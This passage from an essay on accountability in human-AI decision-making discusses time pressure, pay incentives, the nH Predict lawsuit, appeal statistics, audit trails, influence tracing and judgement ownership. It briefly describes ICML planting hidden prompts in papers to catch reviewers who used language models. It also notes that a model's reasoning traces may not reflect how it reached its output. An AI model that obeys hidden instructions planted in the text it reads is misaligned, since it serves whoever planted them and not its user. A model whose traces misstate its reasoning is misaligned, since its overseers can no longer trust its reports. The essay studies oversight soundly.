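The study also had no group that repeated the task without AI. People who estimate percentages by eye sometimes give different answers two weeks apart, so some of the 38 reversals might have happened without AI. A countdown on each image is also not much like a normal working day, when, as the researchers point out, the pressure comes from the number of cases.

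### Why the findings on time differ

Other studies of time limits have had mixed results. Rosbach and colleagues describe an experiment by Rastogi and co-authors in which people predicting students' performance stayed closer to the AI's suggestion when they had less time. But Zong and Guo found that time pressure did not significantly affect anchoring when consumers judged prices, and Rieger and Manzey found that people relied less on automation when time was critical.

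One possible reason is that using advice and checking it both take time, and someone in a hurry may skip whichever takes longer. In the benefits office, a fraud score at the top of the screen takes a second to read, but checking it means going through the file, so staff who are short of time would probably rely on the score. If the advice were a long written recommendation, they might skip reading it.

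Time limits can also change how people divide work with an AI system, and this change is hard to see in the finished product. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) had 40 freelance developers build small web applications with whatever AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. The researchers counted each developer's steps from screen recordings and estimated how many steps an average person would have needed without AI. The score is the share of those steps that the AI saved, so a developer who took 6 steps instead of 10 would score 0.4. Developers with one hour averaged 0.45, and those with four averaged 0.31. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much AI-written code they kept or how much mental effort they reported.

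This is weaker evidence about time pressure than it looks, because Padmakumar and colleagues assumed that time pressure increases reliance and used that assumption to check that their score worked. They also found that developers with higher scores generally did worse on ten questions about how their own program worked, which matters more for accountability. (A few with fairly high scores still did well, apparently because they had used the tool to learn.) Somebody who hands over more of the work to save time may therefore be less able to explain the result afterwards.

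### Sixty files in 480 minutes

The caseworker's quota allows eight minutes per file, or 60 files in a 480-minute day. If a proper reading takes 12 minutes, the caseworker can read at most 40 files properly, and only by giving the other 20 no time at all.

| Files read properly | Minutes left for each of the others |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
| 20 | 6 |
| 30 | 4 |
| 36 | 2 |
| 40 | 0 |

An explanation of the fraud score changes these figures only if it changes the 12 minutes a proper reading takes. If it helps the caseworker find the relevant pages and cuts the reading to 10 minutes, the maximum rises to 48. If reading the explanation adds a minute, the maximum falls to 36. Explanations that people must study carefully, like those in many experiments, could reduce the number of files the office reads properly.

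The figure of 12 minutes is invented, and a real office would have to time its staff on files of different kinds. But if it is roughly right, caseworkers make at least a third of each day's decisions without reading the file properly, and their signatures don't show which ones. Reading all 60 files properly would take 720 minutes, a day's work for one and a half caseworkers. A manager can do this calculation before any claim goes wrong, whoever ought to answer for the quota.

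When a quota leads caseworkers to read some files quickly, it doesn't determine which files those are or whether the claimants gain or lose. The work required for each decision is also an incentive, even if nobody intended it to be. A caseworker who is running late will tend to approve a claim if a refusal requires two paragraphs of reasons and an approval requires one click. The same caseworker will tend to refuse a claim with a high score if approving it means asking a supervisor.

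### Paying people to be careful

An obvious way to discourage careless decisions is to raise the stakes. Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, tested this on 52 people recruited online, who diagnosed an invented disease in X-rays of creatures made of blocks. They diagnosed 40 X-rays alone, then went through them again with an AI system's diagnoses, 12 of which were wrong. One group read that the disease was mild and could earn a £1.50 bonus. The other read that it was life-threatening and could earn £4.50, with a stricter accuracy requirement.

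The people with more at stake took longer over each diagnosis when they had AI support, but they were no more accurate and followed the AI's wrong advice significantly more often. This is surprising because copying the AI every time would have scored 70%, and Johnson had told them that they would start to lose their bonus below 90% accuracy and lose all of it at 75%. They had also practised with the correct answers on display, so they had seen the system make mistakes.

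Johnson suggests that the task left people unsure of their own judgement, and that under pressure they let the AI decide or felt that it shared the responsibility. In the group with less at stake, people who took longer were more likely to stick to their own answers, but this tendency weakened or reversed in the group with more at stake. Johnson didn't control how long people took, and difficult X-rays probably took longer, so the results don't show what giving people more time would do.

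The sample was small and the participants were not clinicians, but the result suggests that organisations may not improve decisions by threatening staff with consequences. People can try harder and still have no way to tell when the advice is wrong, and many explanations did not help them tell either.

### Paying people not to look

Pay can also give people a reason to avoid an explanation. In an experiment reported in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), people recruited online acted as loan officers for a private American lender issuing real $10,000 loans. According to *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026), 2,512 participants considered pairs of unemployed borrowers. The AI system gave one borrower in each pair less than a 10% chance of defaulting and the other more than 90%. Participants could follow its recommendation about which borrower to fund, or override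 it and approve both.

Chan varied how participants earned their bonus. According to Altiorem's summary of the research, *Preference for explainable AI*, some received a fixed 50 cents and others received a dollar if the loan was repaid. Many could choose whether to see an explanation of the AI's prediction. Chan's registration of the trial, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), lists three versions of the explanation. One vaguely described how such a system works, one added SHAP contributions for the borrower's finances, and one also gave contributions for race and gender.

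In *Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, about 80% of participants chose to see the model's prediction, but only about 45% chose to see its explanation. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than the others to choose the prediction and less likely to choose the explanation. Altiorem reports that they avoided explanations 8.8 percentage points more often. The Harvard summary, which covers a December 2025 version of the paper, reports a difference of about 10 points in a condition that drew attention to fairness.

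Participants seem to have avoided the explanation because it might show that the profitable choice was also discriminatory, not because it meant extra reading. When Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with an arbitrary detail, such as whether a phone number was odd or even, the difference between the two groups almost disappeared. The explanation could also change people's decisions. Participants who learned that race and gender had raised the predicted risk were 7.4 points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally.

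Other people disapproved of choosing not to find out whether a recommendation was biased. Participants could pay a small amount to reduce the bonus of somebody who had made a selfish decision. On average, they deducted 13.3% from the earnings of people with the repayment bonus who had accepted a biased recommendation, and the penalties were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to find out about the bias.

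The evidence about the bonus is limited. More than half of all participants skipped the explanation, so most of them had some reason other than pay, perhaps a lack of interest. The two groups also differed in both the size of the bonus and what it depended on. A real loan officer has far more than a dollar at stake, but may also have to face an auditor. Still, the incentive changed who read the explanation while the AI system stayed the same. Giving a manager easy access to the right explanation doesn't help someone like April, the job applicant whom a ranking system may have discriminated against, if the manager is better off not reading it.

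A second experiment by Chan found that people undervalue explanations even when they have no moral reason to avoid them. The AI labelled a loan as high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether that gap was the reason. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those years studying full-time for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because if the gap was the reason for the label, the label was probably wrong. But participants now offered 25.6% less for it. After someone explained this reasoning to them, their offers rose by 23.7%.

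A caseworker could make the same mistake. One who knows that the claimant moved house between filling in two forms has the most to gain from learning whether the address change raised the score, but may see less need to ask because they already have an innocent explanation for the change.

### What managers reward

Even without a formal rule, employers can discourage people from disagreeing with AI. TechRadar's *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice* describes a controlled experiment in which managers gave smaller bonuses to people who did not follow an AI system's advice, even when those people had worked harder and made better decisions. If managers generally behave this way, an employee who suspects the advice is wrong is safer following it. A better explanation of the advice might strengthen that suspicion, but the employee would still lose money by acting on it.

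In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied the records of a company that lends to small businesses, where loan officers see an AI model's recommendation before making the final decision. The officers added more profit, compared with following the recommendations alone, when they gathered and used "soft" information about the borrower. They added less where there were greater "agency issues", meaning conflicts between an employee's interests and the employer's. Because these are patterns in business records, other differences between the loans may explain part of them. They still suggest that the value of having a person decide depends on what that person gains by deciding well.

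### The nH Predict lawsuit

*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* is a Minnesota lawsuit about a prediction, a staff target and who made the decision. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, private alternatives to the American government's health insurance for older people. Its subsidiary naviHealth manages care for patients who have left hospital but still need nursing or rehabilitation, and uses a tool called nH Predict.

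The facts are disputed, and no court has decided them. According to the plaintiffs' *Class Action Complaint* (2023), nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients to predict how much care the patient will need and when they should be able to leave.

Lokken was 91 when he fell at home in May 2022 and broke his leg and ankle. The complaint says he could not exercise for about a month while the fractures healed, and then began physical therapy in a nursing facility. The insurer paid for his care there from 1 July to 20 July. It then stopped, saying more days were "not medically necessary", although the therapist's notes recorded weakness and reduced movement. The insurer rejected his family's appeal. According to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, the family paid for his care for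 nearly a year, until he died.

The plaintiffs allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors. They also allege that it set employees a target of keeping stays in nursing facilities within 1% of the length the tool predicted, and disciplined or dismissed those who deviated. The complaint's source for the target is an investigation by the news site STAT.

If the target existed, its effect would depend on how managers applied it. If they applied it to each patient, an employee would have almost no discretion, since 1% of a predicted 20-day stay is less than five hours. The target makes more sense as an average over many patients. An employee could then let one patient stay five days longer than predicted, but would have to cut about five days from other patients' stays. In either case, an employee who had a perfect explanation of the prediction, and good reason to think it was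 wrong, would still be under pressure to stay close to it.

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides coverage. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) calls it a "care support tool" that helps people anticipate and plan for a patient's needs. Care coordinators, who are nurses, physical therapists and other licensed professionals, may approve coverage but not deny it. If they can't establish that care is necessary, they refer the case to a medical director, a licensed physician who reviews the patient's clinical information individually. The company bases this account on statements by its own staff. It says naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators and 122 medical directors.

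Both accounts could be partly true. A physician might review every denial, as the company says, while a target for coordinators influenced which cases reached the physician and when. The time physicians had for each case would also matter. Potter mentions a lawsuit against another insurer, Cigna, alleging that doctors denied claims in batches at a rate of about one a second. A doctor working at that speed would have the formal right to decide but no effective control. The number of medical directors at naviHealth doesn't show whether they had enough time. As with the caseworker's 60 files, that depends on how many cases they received and how long a proper review takes.

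### The discovery order

Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the plaintiffs' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let those for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith continue. These depend on whether the company kept the promise in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about insurance claims.

The two sides then argued about which documents the company had to hand over. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota largely sided with the plaintiffs in her *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), dated 9 March.

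| Subject | The company must produce | The company may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | Documents on how it works, its aims and expected benefits, and whether its designers meant it to supplant physicians' decisions; the names of those involved | Its data, rules and source code, and the medical guidelines behind it |
| Staff | Evaluations, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
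| Money | Projected savings on care after hospital | The overall revenue and profits of the business |
| Oversight | Documents and membership of its AI Review Board; government investigations of its use of AI in these claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms and AI tools |

The company must also name the employees involved in ending coverage for 300 members of the proposed class. It had objected to producing anything from before July 2019, when it started using nH Predict. Elkins disagreed because changes in incentives, discipline and denials around that date were directly relevant. She cited an October 2024 Senate staff report that found the insurer's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict.

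That increase doesn't isolate the tool's effect, because naviHealth's staff and procedures arrived at the same time. Comparing predictions alone couldn't separate these effects either. The plaintiffs need to know what employees did before and after the change, and what the company told and paid them to do. The order covers this kind of evidence.

The order only modestly supports the thesis that accountability should attach to the conditions under which a decision is made. Elkins treated the model as relevant, since the company must produce documents on how it works. She let the company withhold the source code because the claims are about a contract, and code can't show whether a physician made the decision. In a discrimination lawsuit, the model's rules might be the most important evidence. The legal test for obtaining documents is also fairly easy to meet, and a document can meet it without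 being admissible at trial.

The court also did not find that the company had done anything wrong, and it expressly left open whether nH Predict is used to make coverage decisions at all. Hilton reports in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* that the company later got an extra month, until 29 April, to hand over tens of thousands of documents. The law firm ArentFox Schiff notes in *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* that the public won't be able to see them. In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for evidence and for deciding whether the case can proceed as a class action. By August the two sides were arguing over whether the company could add a new defence based on rates filed with regulators. The *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum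 of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026) objects that the deadline for such changes had passed more than a year earlier.

### Why 90% reversed doesn't mean 90% wrong

Many accounts of the case repeat that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". The figure comes from the complaint, which alleges that over 90% of denials are reversed on appeal and treats this as proof that the model is inaccurate. But the people who appeal are a small and unusual group. Let $a$ be the share of denials that patients appeal, $r$ the share of those appeals that succeed, and $u$ the share of the other denials that were wrong. If every successful appeal corrects a mistake and every failed one confirms a correct denial, the share of all denials that were wrong is

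$$e = a r + (1 - a)\,u.$$

Appeals data show the share of denials that patients appeal ($a$) and the share of appeals that succeed ($r$), but not the share of unappealed denials that were wrong ($u$). Potter reports that across Medicare Advantage insurers in 2023, patients appealed about 12% of denials, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. At 80%, patients appealed 120 of every 1,000 denials and won 96 of those appeals. With that same reversal rate, 9.6% of all denials were wrong if the other 880 were all correct, and 97.6% were wrong if those 880 were all wrong.

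The true figure could be anywhere in between. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the error rate. But some patients with the strongest cases may be too ill to appeal, or have nobody to do it for them.

The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. That figure comes from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, a different kind of insurance, so it may be far too low for Medicare Advantage.

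A reversal doesn't always mean that the denial was a mistake, because the patient may have sent in new records or become more ill since then. A failed appeal doesn't prove that the denial was right. Lokken's family lost their appeal, and the lawsuit is partly about whether he needed more care.

nH Predict predicts the length of a stay, so even a reliable error rate for denials would not measure the tool's accuracy. Testing it would require comparing its predictions with the care that patients needed. How long they actually stayed is a poor substitute. If the insurer stops paying on the predicted date, as the plaintiffs allege, many patients will leave around then because they can't afford to stay, and the prediction will look accurate.

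The reversal rate is still a reason for concern, because reviewers overturned most of the denials they looked at again. By the industry figures, about 90% of denials stand, whether or not they were right, so an insurer that wrongly refuses to pay will usually keep the money. Appeals therefore put little financial pressure on insurers to find their own mistakes, though this doesn't show that any insurer wrongly refuses claims on purpose.

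The missing number, $u$, would be fairly easy to estimate. Independent physicians could review a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed, using the records available at the time and without seeing the tool's prediction. They would need enough time to read each file.

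## Records that let a decision be reconstructed

Physicians who re-examine old denials can work only from what was recorded at the time. Courts have the same problem. The judge in the nH Predict case could order UnitedHealth to hand over pay and disciplinary records, but not records that nobody had kept. Some researchers therefore want organisations to decide in advance what to record, so that an outsider can later reconstruct how a decision was made.

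### Reviewability

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) bases its version of this idea on English administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies. Judges generally examine how an official made a decision, not whether it was the right one. The official must consider everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, avoid even the appearance of bias, and not hand the whole decision to somebody else. Officials have no general duty to give reasons.

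A judge can check much of how a decision was made without understanding the model. To find out whether a fraud score relied on something irrelevant, the judge could look at which features the designers chose, which data they trained the model on and what the office entered about the claimant. Cobbe and colleagues call a process reviewable if its records make such checks possible. Because they borrow the law's approach but not its standards, they think the idea suits private companies too.

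They divide the process into four stages and twelve steps. The last column applies them to the invented benefits office.

| Stage | Steps | Records the office might need |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Problem definition, impact assessment, procurement | Minutes of the meeting that approved fraud scoring, the risk assessment, the supplier's contract |
| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | Where the past cases came from, what counted as fraud in them, which errors the developers tested for |
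| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | Staff training, the score and how the screen displayed it, what happened after the refusal |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | Who audited the system, what they found, what the office changed, what it released and to whom |

Commissioning records show what managers wanted the system for and what it replaced. The contract matters because a supplier may refuse to explain its product. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian who could not find out how an automated system had calculated a rental subsidy, because the system belonged to a third party that claimed intellectual property rights.

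When building a model, developers make choices that later look like facts. For example, they may use school grades as a measure of a student's success, or past fraud findings as a measure of fraud. They also choose what "fair" means. Critics of an American model for predicting reoffending objected that, among people who did not reoffend, it rated black defendants as medium or high risk more than twice as often as white defendants. Its makers replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race. A model generally cannot meet both standards at once, so a reviewer needs to know which one the developers chose and why.

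For the decision-making stage, Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording "what actually occurs", because daily practice tends to differ from the manual. The investigation stage covers checks by both the organisation and regulators, and its findings should lead to changes at the earlier stages.

A record should be relevant to the people likely to demand an account, accurate (including complete and representative), proportionate to what they need to know, and comprehensible to them. This doesn't require recording everything, since people given a million log entries may learn less than people given ten pages. But a partial record can mislead investigators.

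Under the framework, each organisation decides what meets these tests. That is reasonable, given how much systems differ, but it lets the benefits office decide whether its own quota is relevant. Cobbe and colleagues mention staff training, operating procedures and what users see, but not workload or targets, so a manager could follow their list in good faith and leave both out. They call such omissions, where people don't think to record something that matters, "unwitting opacity".

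### Decision provenance

A refusal can also depend on data from outside the office. Suppose a population register contains a wrong address. The fraud model produces a higher score because of that address, the caseworker refuses the claim, and the refusal causes the housing department's software to stop the claimant's rent support. Each organisation knows only its own part in these events.

Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018), in *Decision Provenance*, proposed recording the inputs to a decision, how each system processed them, which organisation was responsible at each point, and what followed. An investigator could then trace the refusal back to the register, and the wrong address forward to other people's decisions. Software could use the same records to prevent errors, for instance by stopping a model from running on data from a different source than its training data.

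Singh and colleagues describe two ways to capture this information. In "disclosed" provenance, programmers write into each application what it should record, so the records are selective but omit whatever the programmers didn't foresee. In "observed" provenance, the underlying platform records every flow of data between applications, which misses less but produces enormous, complicated files. Neither method can capture what an employee was thinking, so somebody has to write that down.

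An AI agent can take dozens of actions in response to one request, which adds to the steps that must be recorded. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log an agent's inputs, tool use, outputs and reasoning traces, including plans it rejected. Where agents from several organisations work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep the records consistent. Reviewers should treat reasoning traces as cautiously as any other text a model writes about itself, because the traces may not reflect how the model reached its output.

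### What a record of a hybrid decision must hold

Someone reconstructing the caseworker's refusal would need at least the following.

| Content | Source |
|---|---|
| Each model's name, version and settings | Software logs |
| Prompts and replies, complete and in order | Software logs |
| What the person saw, and when | Software logs, if the designers provided for it |
| Edits to the model's text, and advice the person overrode | Software logs |
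| Time spent on the case | Software logs, roughly |
| The workload and targets in force | Rotas, memos, appraisal and bonus rules |
| Who could change the targets, the software or the prompt | Minutes, job descriptions, contracts |

Suppose the office's software logged the case like this (the times are invented, like everything else about it):

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:10:00 | The caseworker opens the claim, and the screen shows the score of 60 |
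| 14:10:25 | The caseworker sends the prompt "list the inconsistencies in this file" |
| 14:10:50 | The reply appears, with the two addresses at the top |
| 14:12:05 | The caseworker opens page 3 |
| 14:12:40 | The caseworker opens page 11 |
| 14:15:30 | The caseworker signs the refusal, using the model's wording unchanged |

A reviewer can tell from this record that the caseworker saw the score before anything else and checked the inconsistency, but never opened page 17, which had a tenancy agreement confirming the address. The case took five and a half minutes.

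The log doesn't show why the caseworker stopped at page 11. Two addresses may have seemed conclusive, or it may have been the forty-fifth file of a bad day. The log for the full day would show how many files the caseworker closed, but not whether closing 55 instead of 60 would have led to a warning, or who had the power to lower the target. To find that out, a reviewer needs the office's documents and probably has to interview people.

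Documents are also an incomplete record of how people work. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* points out that everyday practice only partly reflects the rules management issues, because conventions develop through informal talk. An office's written policy could allow staff as much time as a case requires, even though they also have a quota that nobody dares to miss. Documents and logs are therefore most useful together. For example, a reviewer would need both to discover that staff typically open three pages of a file when the policy requires them to read every file in full.

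*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) presents a small open-source tool that keeps technical events and human decisions in one record. Software automatically logs events such as a new model version or a changed prompt template, and people add approvals, attestations and "risk waivers", each with an owner and a rationale. If the office kept using the fraud model after its developers had warned that it was unreliable for people who had recently moved, a waiver would show who accepted that risk. Ojewale and colleagues also recommend recording who can modify the system. An entry such as "quota raised from 50 to 60" would fit the same format, though they don't extend their recommendation to workloads.

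Their tool makes tampering detectable by chaining entries together. Each entry $e_n$ gets a code $h_n$, calculated from its own content and the previous entry's code:

$$h_n = H(e_n, h_{n-1}).$$

The function $H$ gives a completely different result if even one character changes, so altering an old entry breaks the match with every later code. Someone who controls the whole file could still recalculate all the later codes, which is why Ojewale and colleagues suggest depositing codes with an outside timestamping service. The chain also protects false entries as well as true ones. A correction should be a new entry that refers to the old one, as in the log described in *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (2026), so that a reviewer can see both versions.

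An audit trail records the order of events but not their causes, as Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge. The caseworker saw the score before the refusal, but might have refused anyway. If the office had displayed the score last in some randomly chosen cases, it could use its records to compare refusal rates across many decisions and see whether the order changed them.

### Tracing influence through a conversation

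Even with a complete transcript of a longer conversation, a reviewer may struggle to tell who contributed what. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) presents CoTrace, an automated method for working this out. CoTrace treats a goal as an intended outcome, such as a travel plan, plus requirements that can be checked one by one, such as "include a rest stop after lunch".

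The method has four stages:

1. A language model splits the conversation into small actions, identifies the intended outcomes, and labels each action as shaping the goal, carrying it out or neither.
2. It lists the requirements and tracks who created, revised or deleted each one.
3. It judges which earlier actions influenced each requirement, directly or indirectly, and scores the influence from 1 to 5.
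4. The software adds up the scores.

For a speaker $p$ and a requirement $r$, the total is

$$M(p, r) = \sum_{a \in A_p} I(a \rightarrow r),$$

where $A_p$ is the set of that speaker's actions and $I$ is the influence score. Suppose the model drafts a refusal letter, and on reading it the caseworker asks for a reference to the residence rule. The request scores 5 because it created the requirement. If the draft that prompted it scores 3, the caseworker has 62.5% of the influence on that requirement and the model has 37.5%.

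Kim and colleagues applied this to 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. Models accounted for nearly all of the execution but only 11 to 26% of goal shaping. People chose the overall direction, but the models' share of the shaping rose as goals became more specific, and they supplied many of the detailed requirements, especially in technical work.

These shares also depended on how people set up the conversation. In simulations where language models played both parts, the assistant created 31% of the requirements in the basic version and 70% when the simulated user was vague. In another comparison, assistants contributed directly to 43% of requirements when they had to send a message before each use of a tool, compared with 25% when they could act without one. Software designers therefore partly determine how much the AI shapes the task, which is some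 support for treating such design choices as decision conditions.

Ten people then used the tool to look back at their own travel-planning sessions. They lowered their rating of their own contribution to the execution by an average of 1.8 points on a five-point scale, and nine noticed something about the collaboration that they had missed. One realised that they had agreed with the results without making the "micro decisions". Kim and colleagues conclude that people misjudge their own part in such work. That may be right, but they acknowledge that participants had just seen the tool's percentages and may have adjusted their ratings to match.

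One author checked samples of the tool's output and found over 90% of it accurate, but the output depends on which model acts as judge. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-5.2, the two models' groupings of actions into requirements overlapped by 70%. With a small Llama model, the overlap was 28%. The tool's percentages are estimates on an arbitrary scale, and dividing blame according to them would be a mistake.

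The method has a larger problem with the caseworker's refusal. Its instructions exclude the content of a reply from the requirements, so the model's list of inconsistencies would probably count as execution. The caseworker, who wrote a single line, would get nearly all the credit for shaping the task, although the refusal depended on what the model included in the list and what it left out. The method can also miss human work. One participant, who had chosen among the AI's suggestions, complained that the tool didn't record "the cognitive work of choosing".

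### Whether anyone stands behind the judgement

In *When No One Owns the Judgment*, Ye (2026) argues that a trace can show that a judgement came from a model, but even a perfect trace cannot show whether a person has understood the judgement, agrees with it and will answer for it. Ye calls a judgement that nobody is prepared to answer for "unowned".

One of Ye's cases is peer review. One reviewer works out their own criticisms and uses a model only to improve the English. Another submits criticisms that a model wrote and that they could not defend. Both used AI, but only the second failed at the job. Ye thinks it may be acceptable for a third reviewer to take a criticism from a model, check it against the paper and come to agree with it. The second and third reviewers could look the same in a trace.

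Ye describes how ICML, a large machine-learning conference, handled reviewers' use of language models in 2026. A strict track banned the models, and a looser one allowed them for understanding papers and polishing text. The organisers used hidden prompts to catch reviewers who broke the strict rule, then rejected hundreds of submissions connected with reviews that appeared to break it. This method could detect that a model had been involved, but not which judgements the reviewer had delegated to it.

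The other case, reported by Ye, comes from interviews that Xiao and co-authors conducted in Chinese newsrooms. Journalists widely used AI for drafting, summarising and translation but kept quiet about it, because colleagues might think them lazy or careless. They might fully understand and defend their articles and still lose credit if anyone learned they had used AI. Ye calls the result a "dark forest of effort", in which everyone hides their own methods and sees only other people's finished work.

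The argument is convincing about what a trace can prove, and an experiment by Kim and colleagues supports it. Two graduate students acting as teaching assistants examined the same records of a student's AI use, and one gave the work 0 while the other left it at 100. They broadly agreed about what the student had done but disagreed about whether it was acceptable, and no trace could settle that disagreement.

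A trace can disprove ownership of a decision more easily than it can prove it. If a caseworker signs a refusal six seconds after a two-page analysis appears, they clearly didn't consider the analysis. A trace also helps a forum ask better questions. It's harder to prepare an answer to "why didn't you open page 17?" than to "why did you refuse this claim?" Questioning has limits too, since people can sincerely give wrong reasons for a decision, and they could rehearse their answers with a model. Jing (2026), in *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?*, notes that even drafts can be forged, and argues that a public judgement needs someone who gives reasons, can revise it and bears the consequences. Legal duties to keep logs don't remove this need. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) observes that logging under the European Union's AI Act can support human oversight but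 doesn't amount to it.

### The incentive to conceal

If people get less credit when their AI use is recorded, they may avoid the recorded tools or use AI less well. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested this by hiring 450 American freelancers to categorise images with AI recommendations. An evaluator's rating would help determine who got a second job at double the pay. Some workers learned that the evaluator would see only their accuracy, while others learned that the evaluator would also see how often they had changed an answer to match the AI.

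Workers who expected the evaluator to see how often they used the AI's advice changed their answers to match it in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% for other workers, and were less accurate (76.4% against 79.1%). They spent longer on their first answers without improving them, and were no better at choosing which advice to take. Everyone knew that evaluators had been told to consider only how accurate a worker was likely to be on the same AI-assisted task. But the fear of being marked down for using the advice was realistic, because when returning workers rated one another, they penalised three extra uses of it slightly more than one wrong answer.

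This result matters to anyone designing decision records, because those records would include how often a person defers to the AI. The effect on accuracy would differ with a less reliable system, where deferring less often might help.

The penalty for disclosing AI use may fade as AI becomes ordinary. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed four pieces of code with randomly assigned labels. A note that the author had used AI made no detectable difference to ratings of the code or the author, while a junior job title lowered both. Almost 98% of these engineers used AI to write code. An earlier study at a Chinese technology company found a penalty that came almost entirely from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI. Butler and colleagues did not check whether each participant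 noticed the AI note, and they did not measure whether authors feared a penalty.

Freelancers have more reason to worry about disclosing AI use because their next job depends on clients' public ratings, as *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) points out. People also remove evidence of AI use. Research described in *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) found that writers used words like "delve" less once readers had learned to associate them with AI. A record that relies on people to declare their AI use will probably be least complete where disclosure would hurt them most.

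### Judgement ownership checkpoints

Ye proposes that organisations identify the few judgements that somebody must own, and set "judgement ownership checkpoints" for them. At each checkpoint, a named person must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the result, respond to challenges and take responsibility for corrections. A journal might set checkpoints for the assessment of a paper's novelty and the final recommendation, and a newspaper might set one for the factual framing of a story. Under this proposal, nobody needs to record every prompt. Ye also wants disclosures to describe what the AI did, because editing a sentence differs from recommending a decision. People should, in Ye's view, be able to make these disclosures without automatic punishment.

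The benefits office could require caseworkers to look for an innocent explanation, and to write a sentence on why it fails, before they treat "two addresses" as a "false statement".

Ye's proposal is a short position paper and nobody has tested it. The obvious danger is that the checkpoint becomes a formality, which depends largely on whether caseworkers have time for it. If the caseworker refuses ten claims a day and each checkpoint takes three minutes, the office needs to free up 30 minutes a day by cutting the quota from 60 files to 56. If it adds the checkpoint but keeps the quota, the sign-offs will be no better than before. Someone other than the caseworker also has to be accountable for judging that 56 files is a reasonable number.

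### Objections to keeping such records

A reviewer can use the log to see that eight minutes was too short, but a manager could also use it to rank caseworkers by speed. Ye warns, as do Ojewale and colleagues, that process records could enable surveillance of workers. The best response is to restrict who sees what. Managers could get only totals for the whole office, and a reviewer could open an individual's log when a claimant appeals or a random audit selects the case. Almog's experiment suggests that a promise to ignore part of the record isn't enough, so the software should enforce these restrictions and record every access. It would also be fairer to record managers' choices in as much detail as caseworkers' clicks.

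Privacy is harder, because the logs would duplicate claimants' most sensitive information. Cobbe and colleagues note that police or surveillance agencies might want it. Ojewale and colleagues suggest keeping redacted summaries and codes in the main log and the full text in a separate, more tightly controlled store. A code can confirm that a document is the original, but it can't recover a deleted prompt. The full text therefore has to exist somewhere for as long as the claimant, who most needs the record, can appeal. The office could delete it after that.

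Storage cost seems the weakest objection to keeping records of decisions like this one. At 60 files a day and 220 working days, a caseworker handles 13,200 files a year. If each record took up 200 kilobytes, or dozens of pages of plain text, a year's records would total under three gigabytes, less than many phones hold in photographs. Recording every flow of data on a platform, or every screen as video, would cost far more. Reading the records would also cost far more than storing them, but an office can limit that by examining only disputed cases and a random sample.

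The remaining objection is that organisations will write records to protect themselves. Singh and colleagues count this protection as a benefit, since provenance data could clear an organisation that had acted properly, but they also recognise that it gives people a motive to shape the evidence. Staff may learn to write "file reviewed in full" on every case, and managers may set targets orally to keep them off the record. Automatic logs are harder to embellish than written statements, and a forum can compare the two. It helps if a regulator or another outside body decides what the record must contain. A forum could then count a missing entry against whoever should have made it, so keeping no record would no longer be the safest choice.

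## Assigning accountability to those who set the conditions

With a complete record, a forum could see how the caseworker in the invented case came to refuse the claim, but it would still have to decide who should answer for what. The caseworker signed the refusal. Other people set the quota, bought the fraud model and put the score at the top of the screen. The argument for questioning those people has four steps:

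1. The conditions under which people work with an AI system strongly shape their joint decisions.
2. Identifiable people set those conditions.
3. Accountability should follow effective control.
4. Those people therefore owe an account of the conditions they set.

The evidence for the first step is mixed, since some conditions have a strong effect and others don't. The wording of a request can change a model's answer a great deal, but a ten-second countdown made only a small difference to how far pathologists followed an AI system's advice. The rest of the argument depends on who controls the conditions and what obligations that control gives them.

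### Who sets the conditions

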